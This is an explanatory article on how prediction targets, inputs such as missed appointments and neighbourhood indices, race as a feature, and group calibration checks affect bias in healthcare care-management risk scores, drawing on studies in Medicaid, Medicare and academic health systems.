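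The $413 gap is about 8% of average White spending. The closest figure from Obermeyer and colleagues, the $1,144 gap between patients with the same specific conditions, is about 15%. The studies differ too much in place and method for a firm comparison, but label bias from a cost target may be smaller in Medicaid, where patients pay little or nothing for care, though it has not disappeared. Nationally, *Trends in Health Care Use Among Black and White Persons* found that the spending gap between White and Black Americans was wider in inflation-adjusted dollars than at any time since 1963, although Black Americans were in worse health.

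Label bias also affects groups defined by something other than race, such as rural patients. Medicare adjusts its payments to insurers using a score that predicts spending from diagnoses, age and sex. Parikh, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score*, compared the score's predictions with actual spending and deaths among 4.2 million people. For rural patients with both Medicare and Medicaid, the score predicted average spending of $12,810, but actual spending averaged $11,599. When the researchers used the same information to predict deaths within a year, the predicted rate for these patients was 5.5% and the actual rate was 6.7%.

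These rural patients therefore spent less than expected from their diagnoses and died more often. If a developer noticed that the score overpredicted their spending and tried to correct this by adding rural residence as an input, the score would predict spending more accurately, but rural patients would move down the list.

The academic hospital, Medicaid and Medicare samples included no uninsured people, so the argument that cost scores underrate them rests mainly on reasoning. Uninsured people have to pay for care themselves or find a clinic that will reduce the bill, and many presumably put off treatment. An uninsured patient would then cost less than an equally ill insured patient, and a cost score would rank the uninsured patient lower. The commercial score used insurance type as an input, and a similar model trained on data that included uninsured patients could learn directly that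 they cost less. If every patient at a clinic were uninsured and faced the same barriers, low spending would lower all the scores without changing the order much, but most clinics have both insured and uninsured patients competing for the same nurse's time.

### Hospital use and diagnoses as targets

Hospital use seems a better target than cost, because people have less choice about going to hospital with a stroke than about seeing a specialist, but the kind of hospital use matters. Wallace and colleagues found that Black adults on Medicaid had slightly fewer admissions than White adults with the same level of diagnosed illness (0.8 fewer per 100 people a year) but about 16 more emergency department visits. A score that predicted admissions would therefore rank Black patients a little lower than equally ill White patients, and one that predicted emergency visits would rank them higher.

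Many scores, including the UC Davis model, combine emergency visits and hospital admissions. Adults in the Medicaid study had roughly eight times as many emergency visits as admissions, so a combined target mainly reflects emergency visits. This target may suit a clinic looking for people who cannot get ordinary care in time. It is less suitable for finding the sickest patients, because some emergency visits are for minor problems.

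Low hospital use is also hard to interpret. *Trends and Race/Ethnic Disparities in Diabetes-Related Hospital Use in Medicaid Enrollees* compared potentially preventable hospital use among adults with diabetes in nine states from 2008 to 2017. Black enrollees almost always had higher rates than White enrollees, but Hispanic enrollees had lower or similar rates in most states. Hispanic patients may have had milder diabetes, or they may have avoided hospitals because of cost, language or fears about immigration status. A model trained on hospital use would give them low scores either way.

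Diagnosis counts, which did well in the retraining experiment, also depend on access, because a patient has to see a doctor before the record can show a chronic condition. In *Risk factors of undiagnosed and uncontrolled hypertension in primary care patients*, 28.6% of 24,915 patients with high blood pressure had no diagnosis of it. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of being undiagnosed were 43% higher for patients on Medicaid and 32% higher for those who paid for themselves. All of these people were already primary care patients, so underdiagnosis is probably worse among people who rarely see a doctor.

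Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, illustrate the difference between having a disease and having a diagnosis. They trained a diabetes model on a national survey that asked people whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes and also tested their blood. Had they used only the reported diagnoses, the model could have underestimated risk in groups with less access to care. Community clinics seldom have blood tests for everyone, so they cannot easily build a target this way.

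The Medicaid data suggest that the choice could matter a great deal. In the academic hospital, Black patients had more recorded conditions than White patients, an average of 1.9 compared with 1.2. In the three Medicaid states they had slightly fewer, 0.42 compared with 0.48, with the largest shortfalls in mental illness and drug use. The Medicaid averages include children and use a different list of conditions, and they cannot show how much of the difference is due to underdiagnosis. Still, in Medicaid, a score that counted diagnoses might not raise the share of Black patients as it did in the academic hospital.

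Underdiagnosis also affects studies of bias. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) points out that comparing people with the same diagnoses hides part of the disparity if one group has more undiagnosed disease. The $413 gap could be an underestimate for the same reason.

*Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* (2026) examined algorithms that identify "medically frail" adults on Medicaid, a status that matters under new federal community engagement (work) requirements. It found that existing algorithms missed most adults with functional disabilities and disproportionately missed Black, American Indian and Alaska Native, and rural enrollees. The proposed redesign accepts a wider range of diagnoses, adds data from health information exchanges and no longer requires a doctor's certificate. It identified more people in every group and narrowed the racial gaps, but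 differences between rural and urban people of the same race remained. For a care management score, a measure of what patients can do for themselves, such as walking or bathing, might similarly find need that diagnosis codes miss.

### Predicting who would benefit

Cost, hospital use and illness do not measure whether a nurse could help the patient. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. This assumption can be wrong. The man on dialysis in the invented clinic has great needs, but a specialist team already meets most of them.

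The alternative is to predict the benefit itself. Let Y(0) be 1 if a patient would go into hospital without help and 0 if not, let Y(1) be the same with help, and let X stand for the patient's features. Then:

risk = average of Y(0) among patients with features X

benefit = average of Y(0) − Y(1) among patients with features X

If help would cut one patient's risk from 60% to 55% and another's from 25% to 10%, the second patient would come first in a ranking by benefit, because their risk would fall by 15 percentage points instead of 5.

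Records can show how a patient fared with care management or without it, but never both, so developers have to compare patients who got help with similar patients who did not. This works only if, among patients with the same recorded features, who got help had nothing to do with how they would have fared either way. Randomisation makes that true on average. It is usually not true in ordinary clinic data, because nurses may call the patients who seem most motivated, and the patients who answer may have steadier lives. A model trained on such data could count the effect of a stable home as a benefit of care management.

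Health care companies were trying to predict benefit, which they called impactibility, well before current machine-learning methods. For *Impactibility Models* (2010), Lewis interviewed representatives of 30 American organisations in 2008. Some organisations gave priority to patients with conditions that good outpatient care can control, such as heart failure, or to patients with gaps in recommended care. Others tried to match the type of help to the patient. Others excluded people who seemed unlikely to respond, citing grounds that included schizophrenia, addiction, language barriers, housing problems and being a single parent.

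That list describes many of the people community clinics exist to serve. Lewis warned that such exclusions could worsen disparities. Patients who are unlikely to respond to one programme may also still benefit from another. Someone who speaks only Vietnamese will gain little from calls in English, but might gain a lot from a health worker who speaks Vietnamese.

In *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*, DuBard and Jackson (2017) estimated how much North Carolina's Medicaid programme could save by giving each patient care management. They first modelled spending without care management, using the records of 14,839 people who had not received it. They applied this model to 23,455 people who had received it, and subtracted each person's actual spending from the prediction to estimate the savings. They then fitted a second model to find which patient characteristics went with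 larger savings. High scores were uncommon even among very ill patients. Only 11.3% of people with diabetes on dialysis reached the programme's threshold. Poor medication adherence and higher hospital use than a patient's illnesses would explain were better guides to savings than any one diagnosis.

DuBard and Jackson estimated that choosing patients this way would bring two to three times the return of choosing the heaviest hospital users or those with the highest Medicare-style risk scores. That estimate is probably too high, because they did not randomise patients, took their comparison group from an earlier period, and tested the score on the same people whose records were used to build it.

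Measuring benefit in dollars also has the same problem as predicting cost. A group that gets too little care has less spending to cut, and good care management may even raise its costs by providing treatment it lacked. In North Carolina, Hispanic people made up 15.8% of the low-scoring group and 3.0% of the high-scoring group. Age may explain much of this difference, since most of the low-scoring group were children or young people, but a clinic would want to know whether it does before using the score.

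Other measures of benefit can have label bias too. Coots and colleagues describe researchers' concern about models that choose people for lung cancer screening by how many years of life they would gain from it. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy, partly because of social disadvantage, so such a model may predict a smaller gain for them even if screening finds their cancers equally well.

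### A test in Washington State

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison in Medicaid of ranking patients by risk and ranking them by benefit. It followed 9,266 patients of clinics in Washington State, all in the top 30% for predicted risk. One group of clinics kept ranking these patients by risk, while the other switched to predicted benefit, estimated with a causal forest. This method builds many decision trees to find groups of patients in which help seems to make the most difference.

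When the researchers ranked the same patients by risk and by benefit, the top thirds overlapped by only 20.4%. The top thirds of two unrelated rankings would share a third of the names on each list, or a fifth of all the names on either list. So among patients already at high risk, a person's place in one ranking was almost no help in predicting whether they would be near the top of the other. Doctors who reviewed the lists found that the risk ranking favoured people with several chronic conditions and heavy past hospital use. The benefit ranking favoured people with newer or milder disease who had problems such as a refused prescription, missed medicines or a recent loss of access to food. It did not simply pick the easiest patients, as Lewis had feared such models might.

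Sheth and colleagues report that clinics ranking patients by benefit had 92 fewer emergency visits and admissions per 1,000 patients per month than the roughly 188 expected. That would be a very large effect from reordering a list, and there are good reasons to doubt its size. The clinics were not randomised, and four of the five authors worked for Waymark, the company that provided the care management and could profit from the algorithm.

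The reported reductions are also hard to reconcile. Only 31% of patients had any contact with the programme, and their visits fell by a reported 208 per 1,000 per month. If the programme helped only the people it reached, the reduction across all patients should have been about 64, not the reported 92. Something other than care management probably accounts for part of the difference.

The causal forest was trained on about four months of data on patients who had and had not engaged with the programme. It adjusts for recorded differences between the two groups, but not for unrecorded ones such as motivation or stable housing. The evidence that the two rankings select different patients is therefore much stronger than the evidence that one of them halves hospital use.

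### Whether benefit is too hard to estimate

Defenders of risk scores can agree that patients should be ranked by benefit but argue that clinics cannot measure it well enough. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared ranking people by risk with ranking them by estimated benefit, using data from five randomised trials. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, acupuncture for headaches, a treatment for sore throats after surgery, and class sizes in Tennessee schools, but none involved care management. People at higher risk tended to benefit more in most of the trials, but the estimates were very uncertain.

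Choosing people by predicted benefit clearly did better than choosing them by risk in only one of the five trials, the study of class sizes, when the models used only the information a real programme would have. The researchers then let the benefit model use people's actual outcomes, to imitate a much better predictor than anyone has. With that model, choosing by benefit did better in all five trials, and usually still did better when the researchers deliberately biased the data. In general, where predictions of benefit worked at all, choosing by risk was better only if a planner valued a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk more than about 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at the 25th.

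Sharma and Wilder conclude that the main obstacle to ranking patients by benefit is too little data, more than biased data. This is discouraging for a small clinic, since North Carolina used data on 23,455 people who had received care management, about as many patients as the average American health center has. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) notes that ranking by risk can compete with ranking by benefit when samples are small, or when the people at highest risk also gain most. Risk models also avoid assumptions about who got help and why.

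A clinic could instead buy a benefit score from a company with more data, but that score would predict how patients respond to the programme it was developed on. If that programme had pharmacists who resolved refused prescriptions and the clinic has only a nurse who makes calls, the nurse will end up calling people whom only a pharmacist could help. *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events* recommends continued evaluation whenever an organisation uses a benefit score with a new programme or population.

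Some people would rank patients by risk even if benefit were easy to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a model that predicted how long people would stay unemployed. Its predictions were generally unrelated to how much services helped them, but the paper accepts that there can be strong moral reasons to put the people at highest risk first. A clinic might reasonably offer help to a dying patient with nowhere to live, even though that help won't prevent any admissions.

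A clinic that cannot estimate benefit can use gaps in care as a workable substitute. Staff can take a list of patients ranked by illness or hospital use and look for something they could change, such as an unfilled prescription or a missed follow-up. Missing care then becomes a reason to call the patient, whereas it would lower a cost score and make the patient look healthier. This method still depends on diagnosis, because the record of a patient with undiagnosed diabetes shows no gap in diabetes care.

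## Inputs that can bias a score

A score with a well-chosen target can still mislead when the same input means different things for different patients. For example, a model receives the same zero for "no diabetes diagnosis" whether a patient tested negative or was never tested.

### Past visits and diagnoses

The New York points table shows how heavily a score can depend on contact with the health system. The example patient, a single man of 50 with schizophrenia, scored 30.1 points. If he had the same illness and troubles but had never seen a doctor, and the clinic knew only what he had written on a registration form, he would lose the points for emergency visits, admission, schizophrenia, missed appointments, and changes of address and insurer. He would keep 1.9 points for being single, 1.7 for being male and 2.6 for his age, for a total of 6.2, the same score as a healthy single man of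 50.

If a doctor saw him just once and recorded the schizophrenia, he would have 13.9 points. The remaining 16.2 points come from hospital use, missed appointments and changes in registration details. Two equally ill men could therefore be 16 points apart because one goes to the emergency room in a crisis and the other stays at home.

This may not be an error. The New York target is days spent in the system's own hospitals, and a man who stayed away last year may well stay away again, so a low score could be an accurate prediction. Past hospital use is also among the most informative features in the table, and a model without it would be worse at finding people in frequent crisis. A low score does harm when staff take it as a sign of good health. Testing the score against its target will not expose that mistake, because the features and the target both depend on access to care and so tend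 to be correlated.

A clinic can partly guard against bias from missing data by leaving patients with nearly empty records off the ranked list and treating their risk as unknown. Calling these patients to arrange a first check-up would serve them better than ranking them at the bottom.

### Missed appointments and changes of address

In the points table from Ziring and colleagues, missed appointments and changes of zip code add points, so they move a patient towards help.

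These inputs are much harder to interpret for a particular person. Bosch (2026), in *How community data can guide care without labeling patients*, points out that a care team can learn little from a missed appointment about whether the bus ran or whether the patient could afford the fare. A bus route may pass the clinic but stop running before the last appointment ends. A model can use missed visits to predict hospital use without data on the reason, because people who miss visits tend to use hospitals more. But the nurse who calls the patient needs to know the reason, because one patient may want a lift and another an evening appointment.

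The same entry can also count against a patient. If the list gives "missed two appointments" as a reason for a high score, some staff will read it as evidence that the patient is unreliable. Some of the organisations that Lewis interviewed in 2008 already excluded people who seemed unlikely to respond to care management, and missed appointments would be an easy reason to exclude them. A benefit score might exclude these patients automatically if patients who missed appointments in the training data had also engaged less with the programme. Bosch argues that a score should prompt an offer of help, and that using it to deny care can compound the disadvantage the programme was meant to address.

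These features also depend on contact. Patients can miss appointments only if they have them, and a change of address appears only when staff update the record. Holcomb, Oliveira and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting health-related social needs in Medicaid and Medicare populations using machine learning*, matched survey answers from patients in Houston with their medical records. They discarded 2,814 surveys, about 22% of those matched to a record, because the address in the survey was more than a kilometre from the one in the record. Some of these patients had presumably moved without the record showing it. A risk score would give them no points for moving, and any feature that relied on their address would describe the wrong place.

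### Neighbourhood averages

Clinics often lack reliable information about a patient's income or education, so developers attach data about the patient's area. The Area Deprivation Index ranks census block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 residents, by measures such as income, education and housing. The Healthy Places Index is a similar index for California. Everyone in the same area gets the same value. For example, *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, a study of dementia prediction, classed people as having low socioeconomic status if they lived in the most deprived quarter of areas nationally.

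Inferring a person's circumstances from an area's average is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 adults in one area struggle to afford food, and 50 of the 1,000 in another. A model that uses only the area will give everyone in the first area a higher risk score than everyone in the second. The 700 people in the first area who don't struggle to afford food will therefore rank above the 50 in the second who do.

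Area data are fairly weak predictors in practice. Holcomb and colleagues tried to predict social needs from medical records, from census data and from both. Census data generally did worse than medical records, except for predicting who had trouble paying utility bills. Adding census data to the records made little difference to the other predictions. The patients lived in relatively few census tracts, which may have limited how much the census data varied between them.

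*Developing A Fair Individualized Polysocial Risk Score (iPsRS)* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used much richer area data, with 114 measures that included food access, walkability and crime, to predict hospital admission within a year among 10,192 people with type 2 diabetes in Florida. Neighbourhood data alone gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.62. Facts about the person, such as housing and employment, gave 0.70 to 0.71, and the two together gave 0.72.

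Some researchers estimate wealth from the patient's own home instead. *Decentralized subject recruitment for a prospective community surveillance system* describes the HOUSES index, which combines a home's assessed value, floor area, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. The index can distinguish a rich household from a poor one on the same street. But it has no data for someone who sleeps in a car, and three families sharing a large house would look well off.

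Area indices are safer for comparing groups than for ranking individuals, because misjudging one family matters less in a group comparison. UC Davis Health used both the deprivation index and the Healthy Places Index to define social vulnerability when it compared predictions with outcomes, according to *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*. Each group will still contain both richer and poorer people, which tends to make a real gap between groups look smaller than it is.

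### Records with more gaps for some groups

Missing data does more harm when the gaps are uneven across patients. *Assessing socioeconomic bias in machine learning algorithms in health care* (2022) examined models that predicted asthma attacks in children, and compared the poorest quarter, as judged by the HOUSES index, with the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* reports that, in this study, relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others. The balanced error rate, which averages the share of attacks missed and the share of false alarms among children without an attack, was 1.35 times as high for the poorer children.

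The study was small and was done at a single site. It found more gaps and more errors in the same children, so the gaps are a plausible but unproven cause of the errors. The pattern also isn't universal. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* found that models predicting childhood obesity did slightly better for Black children and those on Medicaid than for the whole population.

Social information has especially large gaps. By summer 2020, only about 30% of the more than 2,200 clinic sites sharing OCHIN's record system had recorded any screening for financial needs, such as food, transport or utility bills. Those clinics had screened 11% of their 1.55 million adult patients. The share was 22% for Hispanic Black patients, 14% for non-Hispanic Black patients, 11% for non-Hispanic White patients and 8% for Hispanic White patients.

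Among patients whom the clinics screened, Hispanic Black patients had 87% lower odds of a recorded need than non-Hispanic White patients, after adjustment for income, insurance and other differences. They may have had fewer needs. Or some clinics may have asked everyone while others asked only patients who seemed to be in trouble, or some patients may not have trusted the people asking. A model trained on these answers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

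Developers must also decide how a model treats missing answers. If they count as "no", unscreened patients appear to have no problems. Bosch recommends distinguishing a missing answer about housing from an answer that the patient has stable housing, which is sensible but lets the model learn from the fact that an answer is missing. Huang and colleagues labelled missing social information "unknown" and found that unknown housing had the largest effect of any value in their model, lowering the predicted risk of admission.

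A likely reason is that clinicians write about housing when a patient is in hospital or in difficulty, so patients with no housing note are healthier on average. The lower prediction may be right for most of them, but a homeless patient whom nobody has asked about housing gets the same reduction.

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, tested a partial remedy on a model that predicted readmission among hospital patients with diabetes. They added features that marked missing information and gave under-represented groups more weight in training. The largest gap between racial groups in the share of patients flagged fell from 20.6 percentage points to 12.4. But the groups' error rates became less similar, with a measure of their similarity falling from 0.444 to 0.291 (1 means equal). On a second dataset, of Medicare claims, the gap in the share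 flagged grew slightly. Because both changes were made together, the results do not isolate the effect of marking missing information.

### Predicting social needs or asking about them

If few patients have answered questions about food or housing, a clinic might try to predict the answers. Holcomb and colleagues tested this with data from Accountable Health Communities, a federal programme that screened people on Medicare and Medicaid for social needs. Of 9,800 patients in Houston, 57% reported at least one need, most often food. Boosted trees using medical records and census data predicted the different needs with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.68. Assuming that everyone on Medicaid had a need did worse than any of the models.

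An AUROC of 0.68 might be good enough for deciding whom to ask first, but Holcomb and colleagues recommend that clinics keep offering screening to everyone, because asking only flagged patients would miss many who need help. Clinics also gain less from prediction when needs are this common, because even a perfect model would have flagged more than half of the Houston patients.

The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes a Kaiser Permanente model that predicted food, money or housing problems with an AUROC of 0.68 and performed about equally well across racial and ethnic groups. In a study of 1,550 patients at three other health systems, models had poor to fair accuracy and did worse for non-White and Hispanic patients. The review rated 15 of its 17 studies at high risk of bias, largely because researchers had not tested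 their models on patients from elsewhere.

A higher AUROC can come from an easier target. *Development of a Social Risk Score in the Electronic Health Record* (Hatef et al., 2024) reported an AUROC of 0.702 at Johns Hopkins for predicting whether the record would show a social need in the following year. Only 8% to 12% of patients had a recorded need, depending on the year, compared with the 57% who reported one in Houston. The Johns Hopkins patients mostly lived in better-off areas, so some of that difference is real, but the rest probably reflects needs that nobody asked about or wrote down. The strongest predictor was a previously recorded need, which multiplied the odds by 3.3, so the model may partly predict which patients staff will ask again.

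A polysocial risk score combines many social circumstances into one number. Huang and colleagues built one to predict hospital admission, using personal details that software extracted from clinicians' notes. Within a year, 28.1% of patients with scores in the top 5% were admitted, compared with 2.2% of those in the bottom 10%.

The score did not transfer easily, even within the same health system. *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* applied it to general primary care patients at University of Florida Health, whose social details came mostly from routine screening instead of notes. Before any retraining, its AUROC was about 0.40, which is worse than guessing, since patients with higher scores were less likely to be admitted. Retraining on 70% of the new data raised it to 0.671. "Unknown" may have meant something different in the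 two datasets, since a detail missing from a clinician's notes is not equivalent to a blank on a screening form.

The new data also lacked detail. Smoking and alcohol use were unknown for 99% of patients and drug use for all of them, while insurance was recorded as "no pay" for 99.9%. Age was the most influential feature in the retrained model, even though the score has "social" in its name.

The version of the model with the best AUROC appeared equally fair to Black and White patients only because, at the threshold the researchers used, it missed 99.8% of the patients in each group who were admitted to hospital. When the researchers trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without an admission, it missed 38% of the Black patients who were admitted, 39% of the White patients and 54% of the Hispanic patients.

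Software can also search clinicians' notes, which often contain details that diagnosis codes leave out. At one cancer centre, words about housing and transport appeared more often in the notes of non-White patients and patients with insurance for people on low incomes. A program at Tufts Medical Center searched notes for signs of drug use and was correct for 54% of the patients it flagged. It also found patients whom diagnosis codes had missed, and these patients were more often from minority groups.

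*Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine* (Raths, 2026) describes how Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital uses generative AI to search notes and coded data for 22 kinds of social and behavioural need. The system also suggests community services and helps complete referral forms. Social workers review its assessments and suggestions before they reach patients.

Identifying patients' needs from clinical notes probably suits safety-net hospitals better than predicting them from codes and addresses, because the notes describe the individual patient and a social worker can check the result against them. But it works only if someone asked about those needs and wrote down the answer, so it misses patients who have had no visits.

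### The dispute over race as an input

Supporters of including race in risk scores argue mainly that it improves accuracy. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) treats race, like age or weight, as a fact that may help to predict illness. On this view, race can be included without proof that it causes a disease, because the purpose of a risk estimate is to predict well. If doctors could observe patients' DNA and environments directly, race might add nothing to the prediction. The paper accepts that many patients are offended by the use of race, but suggests that some would agree to it if the health benefit were large enough.

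Opponents fear that race-based predictions encourage doctors to treat race as a biological fact and add to the stigma that patients already face. A statistical objection is that race often stands in for other factors, such as access to care, and those factors can vary between hospitals.

A heart failure score that Coots and colleagues describe illustrates this second problem. In the hospital data behind it, Black patients were less likely to die than others, so the score rated their risk as lower. One possible explanation is that Black patients had more trouble getting into cardiology care, and those who did get in had better access and better health than most. The score could underestimate risk at a safety-net hospital, which may treat many Black patients without those advantages.

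Better measurement can sometimes replace a disputed input such as race. Older equations estimated kidney function from a blood test and gave Black patients a higher result than other patients with the same test value. Critics said this made Black patients look healthier than they were and delayed transplants. Many hospitals responded by calculating everyone's result as if they were White, but this typically underestimated Black patients' kidney function and may have led to wrong diagnoses. Researchers later replaced race with a second blood marker, cystatin C, and got roughly accurate estimates. Community clinics have no comparable measure of the barriers their patients face.

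### How much race changed in a diabetes model

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, measured the benefit of including race and ethnicity in a model of diabetes risk. They used data on about 18,000 adults from a national health survey to build two models, one with age and body mass index and the other with race and ethnicity added.

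The model without race made clear errors. Among Asian Americans with a predicted risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes. Among White Americans with a predicted risk of 2%, just under 1.5% had it. The errors remained after the researchers added family history, waist size, income, insurance, food security and several other features, but including race largely corrected them.

The researchers then asked whether the better predictions would lead to better decisions. They set the cost of screening one person at 1 unit and the benefit of finding a case of diabetes at 70 units. For someone whose true risk is p:

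expected value of screening = 70p − 1

The value is zero when p is 1/70, or about 1.4%, close to the recommended screening threshold of 1.5%. People can expect to gain from screening if their risk is above 1/70 and to lose if it is below.

If a model without race predicts a 1% risk for an Asian American whose true risk is 2%, it would wrongly advise against screening. The loss is 70 × 0.02 − 1, or 0.4 units, which is $40 if a unit is worth $100. For someone with a true risk of 20%, screening is worth 13 units, or $1,300, but the models with and without race would both recommend it. They disagree only about people near the threshold, who have little to gain or lose from screening.

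| Group | Same advice from both models | Average gain per person from including race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

The models with and without race gave 94% of people the same recommendation, and including race raised the total benefit of screening by 0.2%. Coots and colleagues conclude that this small gain must be weighed against the harms of using race, which they did not measure. The dollar amounts are illustrative because they depend on an assumed cost and on the assumption that finding diabetes is worth the same in every group.

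The 0.2% is little reassurance for a care management programme, because diabetes screening is available to anyone who would benefit, whereas a nurse with time for 50 calls has to leave out people who would also benefit. Coots and colleagues considered a case in which only the riskiest half of Americans could be screened, which would raise the risk threshold to about 6%. At that risk, screening is worth 70 × 0.06 − 1, or 3.2 units, so a person whom the model wrongly leaves out loses about $320. They estimate that the gain to racial minorities from including race would then be roughly ten times as large.

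The example also depends on a sound target, which the survey's blood tests provided. With a biased target, adding race can make the bias worse. A model that predicted cost and used race as an input could learn that Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, and rank Black patients even lower.

### Why leaving race out does not remove bias

The commercial cost score that Obermeyer and colleagues tested did not use race, yet it ranked Black patients below equally ill White patients. Excluding race did not prevent this bias, which came from using cost as the prediction target.

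Insurance, neighbourhood, language and past use of care all differ by race in the United States, so together they can give a model much of the same information as race, even if nobody intends it. The readmission model that Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An started from had no race input, but it still flagged racial groups at rates up to 20.6 percentage points apart. This shows that a model without race can treat groups very differently, though it does not prove bias, since the groups may have had different true rates of readmission.

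Deleting every feature related to race would remove past admissions, diagnoses and insurance, leaving little with which to identify ill patients of any race. Replacing race with a measure of social circumstances sometimes works better. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations for heart disease risk use a deprivation index for the patient's zip code instead of race. According to Coots and colleagues, the equations' developers report that predictions for Black patients are suitably accurate. But income and insurance did not fix the diabetes model, so developers have to test each substitute for each outcome.

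That test requires data on race, even when the model does not use it. A clinic that stops recording race because its score is "race-blind" can no longer check whether the score works equally well for Black and White patients. Many clinics are already missing some of this data. At the OCHIN clinics that screened for social needs, race and ethnicity were unknown for 12% of patients who preferred English and 22% of those who preferred Spanish.

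## Calibration across patient groups

A score that understates risk in only one group ranks that group's patients too low. A clinic that records its patients' race, language and insurance can look for such errors by checking whether patients with the same score have the same risk in every group.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, write the condition for calibration by groups as:

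P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every score r and every group g

Y is 1 if the patient has the outcome, R is the score and G is the group. Among patients in group g with score r, the outcome occurs at rate r.

Calibration within a group requires accurate predictions at every score, so a correct average for the group is not enough. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* describes a model whose predicted number of events matched the actual number among Black, White, male and female patients alike. But across the range of scores, its predictions were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points for Black patients and 0.8 to 1.2 points for the other groups. Some Black patients' scores were too high and others' were too low, and these errors cancelled out in the total.

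### Plots, intercepts and slopes

To draw a calibration plot, analysts sort a group's patients by score, divide them into bands, and plot the share of patients in each band who had the outcome against the band's average predicted risk. If the predictions are correct, the points lie on the diagonal. Points above it mean that the model underpredicted risk. Drawing one curve per group shows where calibration differs between groups.

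Two numbers summarise a curve. Both use log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, define them with two regressions on patients whose outcomes are known:

log odds of the outcome = a + L

log odds of the outcome = a′ + bL

L is the log odds of the predicted risk. The calibration intercept, a, is 0 if predictions are right on average, positive if they are too low and negative if they are too high. An intercept of 0.69 means the true odds are twice the predicted odds, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) has a true risk of 33% (1 to 2).

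The calibration slope, b, is 1 if the predictions are spread out correctly and below 1 if they are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and a′ of 0, a predicted risk of 80% corresponds to a true risk of 67%, and a predicted risk of 20% to a true risk of 33%. Slopes below 1 are common in models that have learned chance patterns in their training data.

To test whether two groups differ, analysts add the group to the regression:

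log odds of the outcome = a + bL + cG + d(G × L)

G is 1 for patients in the group of interest and 0 for those in the reference group. If c is positive, patients in the group of interest with a score of 50%, where L is zero, had the outcome more often than reference patients with the same score, and d measures how this gap changes as scores rise. If c and d are both zero, a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, but the score may still be wrong for both.

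### The UC Davis Health evaluation

*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* applied this test to the UC Davis model, which uses 31 features chosen from 215 candidates to predict unplanned admissions and emergency visits. The team dropped 31,470 of the 145,781 patients because they had no risk score or no recorded gender, race or neighbourhood index, and found no substantive differences between them and the 114,311 who remained. But the neighbourhood index was missing for patients with no address on file, so the evaluation provides little evidence about people without a stable home.

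The team tested admissions and emergency visits separately, comparing other racial groups with White patients and other neighbourhoods with the healthiest quarter of neighbourhoods. In the table, "flagged" means a score of 60 or more, the threshold for outreach.

| Group | Patients | Went into hospital | Had an emergency visit | Went into hospital, among those flagged | AUROC for admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
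| White | 68,061 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 20.1% | 0.781 |
| Black | 6,207 | 8.9% | 5.2% | 33.5% | 0.792 |
| Hispanic | 15,806 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 25.2% | 0.757 |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 15,172 | 3.6% | 1.6% | 20.5% | 0.781 |
| Multiracial | 4,180 | 4.4% | 2.3% | 27.2% | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 415 | 6.0% | 1.9% | 27.3% | 0.798 |
| Other | 4,470 | 4.6% | 2.2% | 20.1% | 0.754 |
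| Least healthy quarter of neighbourhoods | 28,675 | 6.9% | 3.7% | 26.0% | 0.769 |
| Second quarter | 28,677 | 4.7% | 2.1% | 21.3% | 0.780 |
| Third quarter | 28,541 | 3.8% | 1.7% | 19.1% | 0.768 |
| Healthiest quarter | 28,418 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 17.9% | 0.765 |

The AUROCs for admission are similar across groups, so a team that checked only how well the model ranked patients within each group would have found little wrong. The calibration test found that, at the same score, Black and Hispanic patients were admitted to hospital significantly more often than White patients, and people in the least healthy neighbourhoods more often than people in the healthiest. It found no difference between men and women.

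The paper's abstract reports log-odds gaps of 0.129 for Black patients, 0.133 for Hispanic patients, 0.120 for Asian American and Pacific Islander patients, 0.245 for multiracial patients and 0.178 for the least healthy quarter of neighbourhoods. If these are differences in level, a gap of 0.129 means the odds of admission were about 14% higher for a Black patient than for a White patient with the same score. The abstract presents all of these as admission results, but the results section reports the Asian American and multiracial gaps for emergency visits.

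The team attributes the underprediction for Asian American and multiracial patients to those groups being small and diverse. Small size is a weak explanation for the Asian American and Pacific Islander group, which had more than twice as many patients as the Black group. For poorer neighbourhoods, the team cites social circumstances and complex health needs that the model does not capture. This explanation is plausible but untested.

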